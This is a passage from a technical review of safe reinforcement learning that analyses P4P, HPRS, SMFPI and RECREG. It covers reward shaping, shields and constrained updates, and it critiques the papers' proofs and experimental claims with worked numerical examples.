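| Agent | Reward | Accuracy (%) | Violations (%) | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no shaping | 5.43 ± 1.94 | 65.84 ± 2.75 | 80.16 ± 11.36 | 7.73 |
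| No shield, P4P potential | 6.43 ± 1.94 | 79.60 ± 2.74 | 74.00 ± 7.49 | 9.49 |
| Shield, no shaping | −11.93 ± 1.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11.93 |
| Shield, P4P potential | 5.82 ± 1.96 | 79.16 ± 2.74 | 0.00 | 10.01 |

The shielded agent without shaping never succeeded, so it collected only the penalty of 1 per turn. With the potential, it succeeded in 79% of conversations and still broke no rules.

A rough calculation shows how mandatory steps can make success so rare. Suppose a conversation lasts 12 turns and the agent picks one of 38 actions at random each time. It takes one particular action at least once in 27% of conversations. If it has to take three particular actions in order, and other actions do no harm, it succeeds in only 0.3%. The real agent also has to recommend a suitable product. With the potential, the agent gets a reward as soon as it completes the first mandatory step.

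Neither unshielded agent learned to obey the rules. The violation rate was 80% without shaping and 74% with it, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. The potential guides an agent toward the steps the rules require, but an unshielded agent can skip those steps and pursue the task reward.

Den Hengst draws the same distinction with restraining bolts, an earlier method that also rewards progress through an automaton. An outside regulator gives these rewards but can't control the agent's actions, so the method can't guarantee safety.

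Den Hengst and colleagues conclude in their abstract that symbolic reasoning was "necessary for safety during and after learning". Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the unshielded agents had no cost limit and received no penalty for breaking a rule, so they had little reason to obey. The results don't show how an agent with a learned multiplier λ would have done, though it would probably have broken some rules during training.

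### Did shaping remove the cost of being safe?

In a poster about the paper, den Hengst and colleagues say that P4P "nullifies costs for being safe". They base this on a comparison between P4P with a shield, which earned 5.82, and the agent with neither shield nor shaping, which earned 5.43. But this comparison changes two things at once, since the shield removed some options and the potential made learning easier.

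Comparing the two shaped agents isolates the effect of the shield. The shield reduced the reward from 6.43 to 5.82 and the accuracy from 79.60% to 79.16%, and both drops are far smaller than the width of the intervals. The rules therefore reduced performance only slightly once the agent had a good potential, although five agents per condition are too few to rule out a moderate loss in reward.

The benefit of P4P grew as den Hengst and colleagues added rules, from each rule alone to all six together. With every set of rules, P4P did about as well as the unshielded baseline and at least as well as the shielded one.

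They also compared c = 1 with c = 8. A value of 1 is low because each turn carries a penalty of 1 and the game doesn't change state on every turn. A value of 8 is high because a trained agent without rules needs about seven turns for the whole task. The agents ended with similar rewards, accuracy and number of turns, but those with c = 8 learned faster. It makes sense that the scale of the potential mattered more here than in the grid world, because the potential must compete with the turn penalty and the errors of a neural network.

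### Does the invariance theorem apply?

Den Hengst relies on the 1999 theorem to argue that P4P preserves the best solution. The formula has the right form, but the published algorithm doesn't set the potential to zero at the end of a run. In the car park, the final action leaves the car outside, where Φ = 2c, so its bonus is 1.8c − 2c = −0.2c. The discounted bonuses then add up to

0.9c + 0.72c − 0.162c = 1.458c.

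With a terminal potential of zero, the last bonus would be −2c and the total would be 0.

This does no harm in the car park, because the remainder only rewards leaving quickly, which is already best. In the recommender, it could tip a close decision toward recommending before the agent knows enough about the customer. If three turns are the minimum and c = 8, the potential after a recommendation is 16, whether or not the product is suitable. With γ = 0.95, an agent that recommends on turn 4 keeps 3.5 more than one that recommends on turn 10. However, the shaped agents had longer conversations than the unshaped, unshielded one, so there is no sign of haste in the results.

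The grid world gives indirect evidence that the program kept a terminal potential. On a route of 125 steps, c = 2 gives the state before the goal a potential of about 250, compared with a task reward of 1. If the potential fell to zero at the goal, the agent would lose almost 250 in reward on the final step, and a Q-learner would probably spend a long time avoiding that step. Instead, the agent with c = 2 learned quickly.

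Estimating c during training raises a separate problem, because the potential changes with it. Suppose that in the car park c is 1 when the agent pushes the button and 2 from then on, and that the terminal potential is zero. The bonuses are 0.9 for the push, 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for driving and −4 at the end. Their discounted total is

0.9 + 1.44 − 3.24 = −0.9

instead of 0, because of the mismatch described earlier for changing potentials.

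This is easy to fix in P4P because Φ(g₀) is zero for any c. If the program changes c only between runs and sets the terminal potential to zero, the bonuses on every complete run total zero. If the agent learns from stored steps, the program must also recompute their bonuses with the current c. Even without these precautions, the error should shrink as the average settles, because a potential that has stopped changing satisfies the original theorem.

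As with any safety automaton, the learner also needs the game state g as input, unless the ordinary state s already contains the relevant history. The published algorithm leaves g out of the learner's update, which may be harmless in the recommender because its state includes a record of the dialogue.

The algorithm computes potentials only for safe game states. The poster assigns rule-breaking states a progress of −∞, which is harmless with a shield because the agent never enters them. An unshielded agent does enter them, and the bonuses can't cancel if one is infinite. The unshielded P4P agents must therefore have used some finite value, and their results may depend on it.

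### When the abstraction or the rule is wrong

Den Hengst writes that P4P preserves optimality even when the prior knowledge is incomplete or incorrect. This claim applies to the potential but not to the shield, although both come from the same abstraction.

Suppose the abstraction of the car park includes a side exit that doesn't exist. The search finds a short route through it, so the agent wastes time looking for the exit. The agent breaks no rule and can eventually learn that the guidance was wrong. But if the abstraction includes a danger that doesn't exist, the shield may block the best action, and further training won't unblock it. Omitting a real danger from the abstraction can be even worse, as in the water-tank example.

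A program can check during a run whether the environment has done something the abstraction excludes. If it has, Den Hengst suggests refining the abstraction or handing control to a person or a fallback policy. Either response limits further damage, but the agent may already be in a state with no safe way out.

The recommender avoided most of this risk because its rules limit only what the agent says and when. The agent can obey them by holding back a recommendation or continuing to explain, so the shield has to predict very little. Safety depends mainly on the labels being correct. If the program wrongly records that a customer has verified the profile, the shield will permit a recommendation that breaks rule 2. Since the experiment used a simulated customer, it doesn't show how often this would happen with real people.

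A mistake in the formula can also make the shield allow unsafe actions. The car-park rule, ¬drive W open, requires only that the gate has been open at some point before the car drives. If the gate opens and closes again while the car waits, the rule lets the agent drive into it. The intended rule is probably G(drive → open), which allows driving only while the gate is open. The two rules have the same effect in the abstraction because its gate never closes once it has opened.

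### How far the results generalise

The results have some breadth because the two environments differ in size and learning algorithm. But the grid world had an exact model, and the recommender is a single simulator with one family of rules. The experiments didn't compare P4P with a hand-designed potential or with other safe learning methods, so they don't show how much of the gain depends on planning over the rules. A simple bonus for completing the mandatory steps might also have helped.

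The shielded baseline's failure also isn't typical. Shielded agents did well without a potential in Pranger and Könighofer's lava task, where the behaviour the shield blocked was also bad for the reward. P4P is likely to help most when the rules require the agent to take unrewarded steps before it can earn a reward.

Den Hengst's later experiments, in a separate chapter of the thesis, suggest another limit. Agents received instructions for a task instead of prohibitions, and could earn extra rewards for following them. In a crafting game, where following the instructions was enough to complete the task, these rewards sped up learning. In a maze, the instructions did not distinguish the right door from the others, and the best weight for the extra reward was zero.

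The recommender's goal, "recommend", is similarly incomplete because recommending any product satisfies it, but shaping still helped there. This is possibly because once the agent regularly reached a recommendation, it received the reward of 20 often enough to learn which products were suitable.

The project page for *Planning for Potential* (P4P) lists only a workshop abstract and a poster, both from 2022, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest later test is in *RECREG*, which bases its automatic potential on the distance to the safety automaton's initial state. That potential doesn't include the task goal, so its poor results are only weak evidence against P4P.

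Other researchers have worked on the main requirement, a reliable abstraction. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most shields assume safety-relevant dynamics that designers seldom know. Their method estimates transition probabilities from samples, allows for the error in those estimates and builds a shield that is safe in the worst case. The shield guarantees, with high confidence, that the agent will satisfy temporal-logic rules with a chosen probability. The agents' returns improved with more samples, because better estimates let the shield allow more actions.

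A learned model of this kind could also supply distances for P4P, but the potential would change each time the model did. Den Hengst and colleagues ask on their poster what happens if the rules change. If a bank added a seventh rule, the designer could compute a new shield and new potentials from the updated game. The agent's value estimates would still reflect the old rules and the old potential, so it would need further training, which it could do behind the new shield.

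## How can ranked requirements supply the potential?

P4P measures progress by counting steps in a small discrete model. Many robot tasks have no such model, and their requirements concern continuous quantities such as angles and distances. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) builds the potential directly from those quantities. The designer lists the requirements and sorts them into three classes by importance, and the method, hierarchical potential-based reward shaping (HPRS), computes the bonus.

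A cart-pole task shows why the ranking matters. A cart carries a pole hinged at its base and has to reach a target beyond a hanging obstacle. An upright pole would hit the obstacle, so the agent has to give up balance for a while, letting the pole tip to pass underneath and then recovering before the pole falls.

### Four operators and a ranking

Each requirement applies one of four operators to a condition on the current state.

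| Operator | Class | When an episode satisfies it | In the cart-pole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ensure | Safety | The condition holds at every step | Stay on the track, don't drop the pole, don't hit the obstacle |
| achieve | Target | The condition holds at least once | Not used |
| conquer | Target | The condition holds from some step until the end | Reach the target and stay there |
| encourage | Comfort | Always | Keep the pole nearly upright |

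Safety ranks above the target, which ranks above comfort. Requirements in the same class have no order among themselves, and each task has exactly one target. Violating an "encourage" requirement never makes an episode fail, but the agent should meet it as often as it can without compromising a more important requirement.

The task reward is sparse, with 1 for every step that ends in a state where the target condition holds and 0 otherwise. An episode ends when the agent breaks a safety requirement, runs out of time or completes the target.

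### One potential for the cart-pole

The program writes each condition as f(s) ≥ 0 and turns it into a score between 0 and 1. A safety requirement scores 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A target or comfort requirement also scores 1 when the condition holds, but otherwise it scores

1 − f(s)/l,

where l is the most negative value f can take. The score therefore falls gradually to 0 as the violation approaches its worst. The potential adds up all the scores, after multiplying each one by the scores of every requirement ranked above it. With S₁, S₂ and S₃ for the three safety scores, T for the target and C for comfort, the cart-pole's potential is

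Φ = S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₁S₂S₃T + S₁S₂S₃TC.

As an invented example, suppose the target is at most 2 metres away, the pole counts as balanced up to 10° from vertical, and it counts as fallen beyond 40°. At 1.2 metres from the target, T = 1 − 1.2/2 = 0.4. With the pole leaning at 25°, f is 10 − 25 = −15 and l is 10 − 40 = −30, so C = 0.5.

| Situation | Safety scores | T | C | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
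| Start, 2 m away, upright | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Before the obstacle, 1.2 m away, upright | 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Same place, leaning at 25° | 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Under the obstacle, 1 m away, leaning at 25° | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.75 |
| Hitting the obstacle, 1 m away, upright | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| At the target, upright | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Tipping the pole before the obstacle lowers the potential by 0.2. If comfort had a fixed weight of 1, the drop would be 0.5, and the agent would have to move much further to offset it. At the start, where T is 0, tipping the pole does not change the potential. Hitting the obstacle lowers the potential by 1.8, because one failed safety score also sets the target and comfort terms to zero.

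### What the invariance proof covers

Berducci and colleagues use the bonus Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and prove that it preserves the optimal policy when γ = 1. In the journal version, *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025), they say they implemented this formula but list a discount factor of 0.99 for all eight training tasks. As explained earlier, when γ is below 1 the bonuses leave an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. At Φ = 4 this is 0.04 per step, but over a long run at that potential the discounted extras add up to almost 4. Completing an "achieve" target adds at most 1 to the reward.

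The proof also requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends, and neither version sets it to zero there. If the program applies the formula to the last state as it does to the others, the return of a cart-pole episode with γ = 1 still includes 5 for finishing upright at the target and 2 for hitting the obstacle.

Both errors probably help the designer. The task reward doesn't include comfort, so under exact potential-based shaping, comfort could not affect which policies are optimal. The leftover terms amount to a small reward for being in safe and comfortable states, which the designer wanted, although the theorem doesn't cover it.

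The task reward doesn't rank safety above the target either. Suppose one policy reaches an "achieve" target in 80% of episodes and crashes in the rest, while another reaches it in 70%, runs out of time in the rest and never crashes. Without discounting, the first policy has the higher expected task reward, 0.8 to 0.7, and exact shaping would preserve that order. Berducci and colleagues judge finished episodes with a separate metric, which gives 1 for safety, 0.5 for the target and up to 0.25 for comfort. Leaving comfort aside, the second policy scores higher on this metric, averaging 1.35 to the first policy's 1.2.

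### Eight benchmarks

The 2021 preprint tested HPRS on five simulated tasks, and the journal version tested it on eight: the cart-pole, a lunar lander with an obstacle near its pad, a two-legged walker on flat and on rough ground, two driving tasks, and two walking robots, one four-legged and one humanoid.

Berducci and colleagues compared HPRS with several other rewards:

- The expert reward is the one that came with each environment.
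- TLTL treats the whole task as one logical formula and scores each complete episode by how strongly it satisfies the formula.
- BHNR does something similar over a sliding window of recent steps, so that feedback arrives sooner.
- MORL adds up the scores of the requirements with fixed weights, either all equal or halved from one class to the next.

*HPRS* trained ten agents for each reward and tested each agent on 50 episodes. The table gives the reported percentage of episodes in which the agent both stayed safe and reached the target.

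| Task | HPRS | Expert | MORL, equal | MORL, halved | TLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 87 | 78 | 90 | 78 | 0 |
| Lunar lander | 91 | 72 | 91 | 91 | 0 |
| Walker, flat | 96 | 99 | 40 | 43 | 45 |
| Walker, rough | 85 | 29 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Driving | 73 | 74 | 69 | 75 | 32 |
| Following a car | 99 | 97 | 73 | 81 | 12 |
| Four-legged robot | 90 | 96 | 73 | 7 | 0 |
| Humanoid | 74 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

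BHNR succeeded only on the lunar lander, in 49% of episodes. HPRS's result on rough ground is the most impressive, particularly because Berducci and colleagues had tuned the learning algorithm for that task on the expert reward. HPRS was also the only automatic method that worked reasonably well on every task. Fixed weights did just as well on the simpler tasks but failed on the walkers and the humanoid, which supports letting the weights change with the state.

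Berducci and colleagues' claim that HPRS came within 5% of the best method in all the tasks is true only on a stricter measure that also weights success by comfort. When comfort is not counted, HPRS was 25 points behind the expert reward on the humanoid and 6 points behind on the four-legged robot.

Berducci and colleagues didn't compare HPRS with the sparse task reward alone, so they didn't measure how much HPRS improves on it. They call that reward completely ineffective in complex tasks, which is plausible. The trained agents still broke a safety requirement in 15% of episodes on rough ground, 10% with the four-legged robot and 8% with the cart-pole.

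### Comfort, and two tasks on a model car

Berducci and colleagues tested whether the lowest class, comfort, has any effect by removing its requirements from the potential and training again. On flat ground, the walker kept its body at a comfortable angle 80% of the time when trained with the comfort requirements and 33% without them. In the driving task, the car changed its controls smoothly 70% of the time with them and 32% without.

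The car met some requirements less often. It exceeded the minimum speed only 48% of the time instead of 89%, although it obeyed the speed limit 99% of the time instead of 36%. Comfort requirements conflict with the target and with each other, and the ranking does not prioritize one comfort requirement over another because they all belong to the same class.

These gains are hard to attribute to potential-based shaping, since exact shaping would leave the agent indifferent between comfortable and uncomfortable ways of earning the same task reward. Either the shaping terms that did not cancel rewarded comfort, or the bonuses led the agents to comfortable behavior early in training and later training did not reverse it. Repeating the experiment with the discounted formula and a final potential of zero would distinguish between these explanations.

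The robot trials used model race cars a tenth of full size. Berducci and colleagues trained the driving policies entirely in simulation, on maps of real tracks, and randomised the sensor noise and the strength of the steering and motor so that the policies could handle differences between the simulator and the car. On the car, the policy took laser scanner readings as input and set the speed and steering angle ten times a second. One car drove a full lap of a 21.25-metre track with tight turns. In a second task, a car followed another at a comfortable distance on a 13.5-metre track.

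The paper doesn't report how many attempts or collisions the real cars had, or their success rate, so the trials show that the transfer can work but not how reliably. All the learning took place in simulation, so the trials also don't test safety during training.

### Turning safety into limits

Berducci and Grosu move the safety requirements out of the potential and into the constraints of a CMDP. Each safety requirement gets its own cost signal, which is 1 when the agent enters a state that violates it and 0 otherwise. The designer sets a limit dᵢ on the expected discounted total of each cost. The reward still consists of 1 for each step at the target, and the potential keeps only the target and comfort terms:

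Φ = T + TC.

In the original version, the safety scores guide the agent but don't change which policy is best if the shaping is exact. A limit can change which policy is best because it rules some policies out. With a limit of 0.1 on crashes and no discounting, the policy that crashes in 20% of episodes is infeasible, so the agent should prefer the one that never crashes, even though it reaches the target less often. Unlike a penalty in the task reward, a limit doesn't have to be tuned to the size of the reward, and the binary cost needs only a program that can detect a violation.

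Berducci and Grosu say the limit is intuitive because it can be read as a failure probability discounted over time. But discounting can allow a failure rate well above the limit. A violation ends the episode, so each episode has at most one. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 100 counts as 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If all failures happened around that step, a limit of 0.05 would allow the agent to fail in about 14% of episodes. A designer who wants failures in at most 5% of episodes should leave the cost undiscounted. Doing so doesn't affect the shaping guarantee.

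### Does their corollary hold?

Berducci and Grosu state that the optimal policy of the shaped CMDP is also optimal for the original one. Their shaping term is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which corrects the discount. They rely on the 1999 theorem, but shaping shifts returns by a constant, which supports the same conclusion under constraints.

In their model, every episode moves to a final absorbing state when the agent violates a safety requirement, completes the target or runs out of time. They don't give this state a potential, and the formula can't supply one because the state isn't physical and has no distance or angle.

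In theory, any fixed value k works if γ is below 1. The agent gains k on arrival, then receives a bonus of γk − k at each further step in the absorbing state. The discounted sum of these bonuses is −k, which cancels the gain. But training programs usually stop when the episode ends, before the later bonuses are applied, so in practice the corollary holds only if k is zero.

Using the potential of the last physical state would reward some crashes. In the cart-pole example with the safety terms removed, the potential is 0.8 just before the obstacle with the pole upright, 0.75 when the pole passes underneath at an angle, and 1 when the upright pole hits the obstacle. If each move takes one step, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 1 − 0.8 = 0.19 for hitting the obstacle and 0.99 × 0.75 − 0.8 ≈ −0.06 for ducking under it. An agent that crashes this way on step 50 also keeps 0.99⁵⁰ × 1 ≈ 0.61 in discounted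 shaping reward, while one that stays at the start until time runs out keeps 0, although neither has earned any task reward.

The cost limit would still restrict how often the agent could crash, but within that limit the agent would have a reason to crash rather than give up. Setting the final potential to zero changes the bonus for hitting the obstacle to −0.8 and removes the leftover reward. It also improves the early guidance here, because the potentials are positive.

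### Testing an update before using it

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy in the direction that seems to raise the return. Even when the reward is correct, one step that is too large can ruin a policy that worked well. Berducci and Grosu therefore let the agent act on a new policy only after the policy's estimated violations have passed a statistical test. They call an update procedure "correct-by-construction" if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected costs are no higher than the old one's. This is safety in the second of the three senses given in the first section.

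The program estimates the new policy's safety from runs collected with the current policy, because trying out the new policy would carry the risk that the test is meant to avoid. It reweights these runs by importance sampling, multiplying each run's cost by the probability that the new policy would have chosen the same actions, divided by the probability that the current policy would have.

Suppose the current policy in the two-route example takes the short route half the time and the candidate would take it a quarter of the time. Each run on the short route has a cost of 1 and a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The runs on the long route have no cost, so their weights don't affect the estimate. If 10 of 20 runs took the short route, the estimated cost is (10 × 0.5)/20 = 0.25, which matches the candidate's expected cost.

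The program then adds a safety margin based on Student's t distribution. With δ = 0.05, the upper bound is

0.25 + 1.73 × 0.257/√20 ≈ 0.35,

where 0.257 is the standard deviation of the weighted costs. This is below the current policy's cost of 0.5, so the program accepts the candidate. A candidate that took the short route 40% of the time would also be an improvement, but its bound from the same runs would be about 0.56, and the program would reject it. With 100 runs the bound falls to about 0.47 and the candidate passes. Small improvements therefore need a lot of data. If there are k safety requirements, the program tests each one at δ/k so that the overall chance of error stays below δ.

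### Where the guarantee is weaker than it looks

Importance weights can become extreme on long runs because they multiply over steps. If the candidate is 2% more likely than the current policy to choose each action in a run of 200 steps, that run has a weight of about 52. A few such runs can dominate the average, but the t-test assumes that averages are roughly normally distributed. Berducci and Grosu consider this assumption reasonable for large samples, but with long runs a sample may have to be very large.

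The proof also assumes the threshold is the current policy's true cost, but the program may only have an estimate. If the true cost is 0.5 but 12 of 20 runs happened to take the short route, the threshold is 0.6, and a candidate with a true cost of 0.55 could pass. Using the designer's limit as the threshold avoids this problem, and any policy that passes is then likely to be feasible.

The published algorithm also has a problem with repeated testing, because it keeps updating the candidate and testing it on the same held-out runs until one version passes or it reaches a maximum number of attempts. Each test has an error rate of up to δ, but the proof doesn't account for the number of tests. With δ = 0.05 and ten unsafe candidates, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 50%. Dividing δ by the maximum number of attempts would fix this, but it would make the test stricter and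 learning slower. Even then, the guarantee covers only one accepted update at a time, so errors can accumulate over a long training run.

### Model-free and model-based versions

The model-free version, safe model-free policy improvement (SMFPI), splits the recorded runs into two parts. It updates the policy on one part, using a policy gradient on the shaped reward, and tests the result on the other. If no candidate passes, it keeps the current policy and collects more data.

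The gradient contains no cost term. This does little harm in the cart-pole, where dropping the pole ends the episode and forfeits later reward, so policies with higher reward also tend to violate less. In the two-route example, however, the reward always pushes the agent toward the short route. If the agent starts by taking that route on 60% of runs, far above the limit of 0.25, and the threshold is set to its current cost, any update that follows the gradient raises the cost. The test should therefore reject nearly all updates, leaving the agent at about 60%. The test keeps the policy from becoming less safe, but another mechanism is needed to make it safer.

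SMBPI, the model-based version, trains several neural networks to predict how each action will change the state, then trains the policy on short simulated runs that start from recorded states. Using several networks makes the policy less likely to exploit the errors of any one. When a simulated run becomes unsafe, the program either moves it to an absorbing state with a repeated penalty or learns multipliers for the costs. Simulated violations do no damage. The program still tests each candidate against real runs before the agent uses it, so an inaccurate model can waste time on candidates that fail but doesn't remove the need to pass this test.

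Simulated training may also move the policy far from the one that collected the data. The importance weights then become more extreme, the upper bounds grow, and the program rejects more candidates, including good ones. Berducci and Grosu report no experiment with SMBPI, so it is unclear how much of its expected saving in data would remain once the test is applied.

### What the shaping contributed and what the test contributed

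Berducci and Grosu evaluated the shaping and the update test separately. For the shaping, they compared HPRS with TLTL and BHNR on the cart-pole with the obstacle and on the two-legged walker, with five runs per method. They present the results as evidence that their reward is effective. Like the other HPRS papers, theirs does not compare HPRS with the sparse reward.

They evaluated the update test on an easier cart-pole task, in which the agent had to stay near a goal and keep the pole up for 200 steps. They set δ = 0.05 and compared SMFPI with an ordinary policy gradient method that accepts every update, using five runs at each of two learning rates.

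| Learning rate | Ordinary policy gradient | SMFPI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 (suitable) | Return rises and cost falls, faster than with SMFPI | Return rises and cost falls |
| 0.25 (too high) | Results vary widely and the cost swings sharply | Steady improvement, with much less variation |

With a suitable learning rate, the test only slowed learning. It helped when the updates were too large, but in a simulator the designer could fix that by choosing a smaller learning rate. Berducci and Grosu reply that trial and error isn't always an option in critical applications, which is a good argument for using the test on real equipment. However, the agent started from a random policy, which often drops the pole. The test kept the cost from rising much but didn't prevent the violations the early policies were already causing.

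No experiment combined the two parts and then removed each in turn, so the results can't show whether shaping helps or hinders the update test. A good potential should produce candidates that pass the test sooner, but one that rewards hitting the obstacle would produce candidates that keep failing. The experiments also didn't compare SMFPI with a method designed for constraints, such as one with a learned multiplier.

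## What happens when the potential rewards staying safe instead of making progress?

P4P and HPRS use potentials that rise as the agent gets closer to its goal. A designer could instead base the potential only on the safety rule, so that it rises as the agent moves away from a violation. Such a potential can steer an agent away from hazards early in training, but it doesn't guide the agent toward the goal, and it can make standing still look better than finishing.

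Suppose the agent in the two-route example can also wait at B for no reward. The designer sets Φ to 2 at A and B, where the hazard is out of reach, and to 0 everywhere else. This works well at S, because moving to A earns a bonus of 1.8 and entering H earns none. But at B, entering G gives a shaped reward of 1 − 2 = −1, while waiting gives 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. Waiting forever would give a discounted total of −2, so a fully trained agent enters G. After entering G once, the simple learner from the first section has to wait seven times before its estimate for waiting falls below −1.

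Keeping Φ below the goal reward of 1, as recommended earlier, removes this delay. But if A and B have the same potential, moving from A to B still earns no more than waiting at A.

### How RECREG combines two policies

Goodall and Belardinelli tested potentials of this kind as a small part of *RECREG*, a shielding method that can also work when the transition probabilities are unknown. The agent should earn as much reward as possible while obeying a rule with probability at least 1 − ε over a whole run. A safety automaton tracks the rule, and the agent observes the automaton's state.

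RECREG trains two policies at once. The task policy maximises reward, and the backup policy minimises the probability of ever breaking the rule. When the task policy proposes an action, the program estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If that probability is below the risk threshold for the current step, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it takes the backup policy's action.

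The thresholds for all steps must add up to at most ε. With ε = 0.025 and 250 steps, an even split allows a risk of 0.0001 per step. Goodall and Belardinelli consider an even split too conservative. They describe a running budget that shrinks only by the immediate risk the agent takes at each step.

The task policy learns a value of zero for any action the shield blocks. This works because the convergence proof assumes that rewards are never negative, so a blocked action never looks better than a permitted one. Shaping the task reward would violate that assumption. A blocked action with a value of zero can then look better than a permitted one with a negative shaped value, as in the earlier example of removing a shield, so the task policy would keep proposing the blocked action. The program would have to give blocked actions a value of −Φ(s) instead of zero.

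The strength of the safety guarantee depends on what the program knows:

- With known transition probabilities, the bound holds from the start of training.
- With probabilities estimated from experience, it holds with high confidence once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough.
- In the model-free version, which learns the risk of each action directly, it holds only once the estimates have converged.

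The shaping tests used the model-free version, where a poorly trained backup policy can cause safety violations as well as lost reward. Even without shaping, this version avoided the ghost in 89% of episodes in a small Pac-Man game with 8,124 states, against a target of 99%.

### The bomb grid

The shaping tests used Colour Bomb Gridworld V2, a 15 × 15 grid with coloured goal squares and bomb squares. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering a coloured square, then restarts from a random starting square. An episode lasts 250 steps, and each step has a 10% chance of replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one.

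The rule lets an agent enter a bomb square but requires it to stay on a bomb for one extra step before leaving, according to *LTL Safety Colour Bomb* in the documentation for MASA, the software library behind the experiments. *RECREG* prints the formula as (¬B ∧ XB) → XB, where B means "on a bomb" and X means "at the next step". Every run satisfies that formula, so it is presumably a misprint.

The table shows the main results for this rule, before any shaping. The figures are averages over the last 100 training episodes and ten random seeds. QL-λ is Q-learning with a fixed penalty, here λ = 10.

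| Learner | Return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no safety mechanism | 32.7 | 0% |
| QL-λ | 22.7 | 94.9% |
| RECREG, model-free | 22.0 | 97.8% |
| RECREG, model-based | 24.9 | 96.7% |

Ordinary Q-learning broke the rule in every episode and earned about a third more reward than the best of the safer learners, so safety and reward clearly conflict here. The results table lists a safety target of 99%, which no learner in the table reached. The environment description instead lists 97.5%, which only model-free RECREG reached.

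### Two potentials for one rule

Goodall and Belardinelli compared two ways of giving each automaton state q a score v(q). Both change the cost and leave the task reward alone:

C′ = C + γv(q′) − v(q).

Because this is a cost, a higher score marks a worse state.

The "automated" potential caused the trouble, not the "cycle-based" one. The automated potential comes from value iteration on the automaton, a standard way to compute values when the transitions are known, and gives higher scores to states closer to a violation. The cycle-based potential is the number of steps on the shortest path back to the automaton's initial state, so it encourages the agent to return to normal quickly.

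A small reconstruction shows how the automated and cycle-based scores differ. Suppose the automaton has four states: ordinary, just entered a bomb, stayed the extra step, and violated. If value iteration uses a discount factor of 0.9 and counts a violation as 1, the automated scores of the first three states are 0.9, 1 and 0.81. Their cycle-based scores are 0, 2 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the shaping adds the following costs.

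| Step | Automated | Cycle-based |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on ordinary squares | −0.045 | 0 |
| Enter a bomb square | 0.05 | 1.90 |
| Stay for the extra step | −0.23 | −1.05 |
| Leave the bomb | 0.045 | −1.00 |

Both potentials discourage the agent from entering a bomb and reward it for staying the extra step. The automated potential also gives the agent a small reward for every step on ordinary squares, where the cycle-based potential gives none.

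### What the tests found

All the shaped learners used counterfactual experiences. After each real step, the program works out what would have happened if the automaton had been in each of its other states, and trains on those imagined steps too. Without them, both RECREG and QL-λ learned slowly.

| Learner | Automated potential | Cycle-based potential |
|---|---|---|
| RECREG, model-free | Slightly less stable, settled on a worse policy | More stable, reached the optimum |
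| QL-λ | Collapsed to the safest policy, with no reward | Improved both safety and reward |

These descriptions come from Goodall and Belardinelli, who present the results as learning curves without a table of final values. They don't give a separate number of seeds for the shaping tests, and they describe the rule's automaton as having 22 states in one place and 4 in another. The 22 matches a different rule for the same grid, which requires an agent that touches a bomb to reach a medic square within ten steps and stay there, so it is unclear which rule the shaped learners had to obey.

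The evidence shows only that, in one environment, the choice of safety potential determined whether the learned policy was useful or useless. The tests included no potential based on distance to the coloured squares, so they don't show whether a goal-directed potential would have done better.

### Why the collapse doesn't refute the theorem

When the penalty is fixed, as in QL-λ, shaping the cost is equivalent to shaping the reward with Φ = −λv. Exact shaping therefore can't change which policy is best. If the shaped learner earned no reward while the unshaped one earned about 22 per episode, then at least one of them had not found its optimal policy, or the shaping terms did not cancel.

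Goodall and Belardinelli see the collapse as a sign that penalties are difficult to tune, since small shifts in the cost can upset the balance between safety and reward. They didn't test this by varying λ with the potential in place. Exact shaping leaves that balance unchanged for a fully trained agent, so a badly chosen λ can't be the whole explanation. The explanations below are also hypotheses.

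One possible explanation is that the automated potential had the wrong overall level. With λ = 10 and the scores above, each step on ordinary squares earns the learner 0.45, almost half the reward for reaching a coloured square. By Wiewiora's result, this is equivalent to starting all value estimates on ordinary squares at −9, far below their true values. The learner may then keep repeating the first harmless action it tries, because every untried action looks worse. The cycle-based potential is zero on ordinary squares, so it doesn't have this effect.

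How plausible this is depends on how the agent explored. *RECREG* lists two options without specifying which one these tests used. One is an ε-greedy rule that starts fully random and becomes greedier over 250,000 steps, which should be enough to try every action on every square about a hundred times and largely correct the low starting estimates. The other is a Boltzmann rule with a temperature of 0.05, which makes an action about 8,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose estimate is 0.45 lower, so the agent could easily get stuck.

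The size of the bonuses is a less likely cause of the collapse. In the reconstruction, the cycle-based potential penalises the first step onto a bomb by 19 after multiplication by λ, compared with 0.5 for the automated one. If large shaping terms were enough to cause a collapse, the cycle-based potential should have done more damage than the automated one.

Errors in how the shaping handles violations don't fully explain the results either. The cycle-based potential gives violating states an infinite score, so it isn't strictly potential-based, because the theorem requires finite potentials. The code in MASA avoids infinite costs by setting the shaping term to zero when the automaton enters or leaves a violating state. It therefore never subtracts the score of the last safe state, which adds 1 to the cost of a violation under the automated potential and 2 under the cycle-based one. If the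 tests used this code, the error pushed both learners towards caution and can't by itself explain their opposite results.

Finally, the collapsed learner might have recovered with more training. The 250-step limit probably didn't cause the collapse, because with γ = 0.95 any potential left after 250 steps is discounted to almost nothing.

### A discount mismatch in the backup policy

With RECREG, shaping affects only the training of the backup policy. If that policy gets worse, the program estimates a higher risk for many actions and blocks them, so the task policy can get less reward even though its own reward signal hasn't changed.

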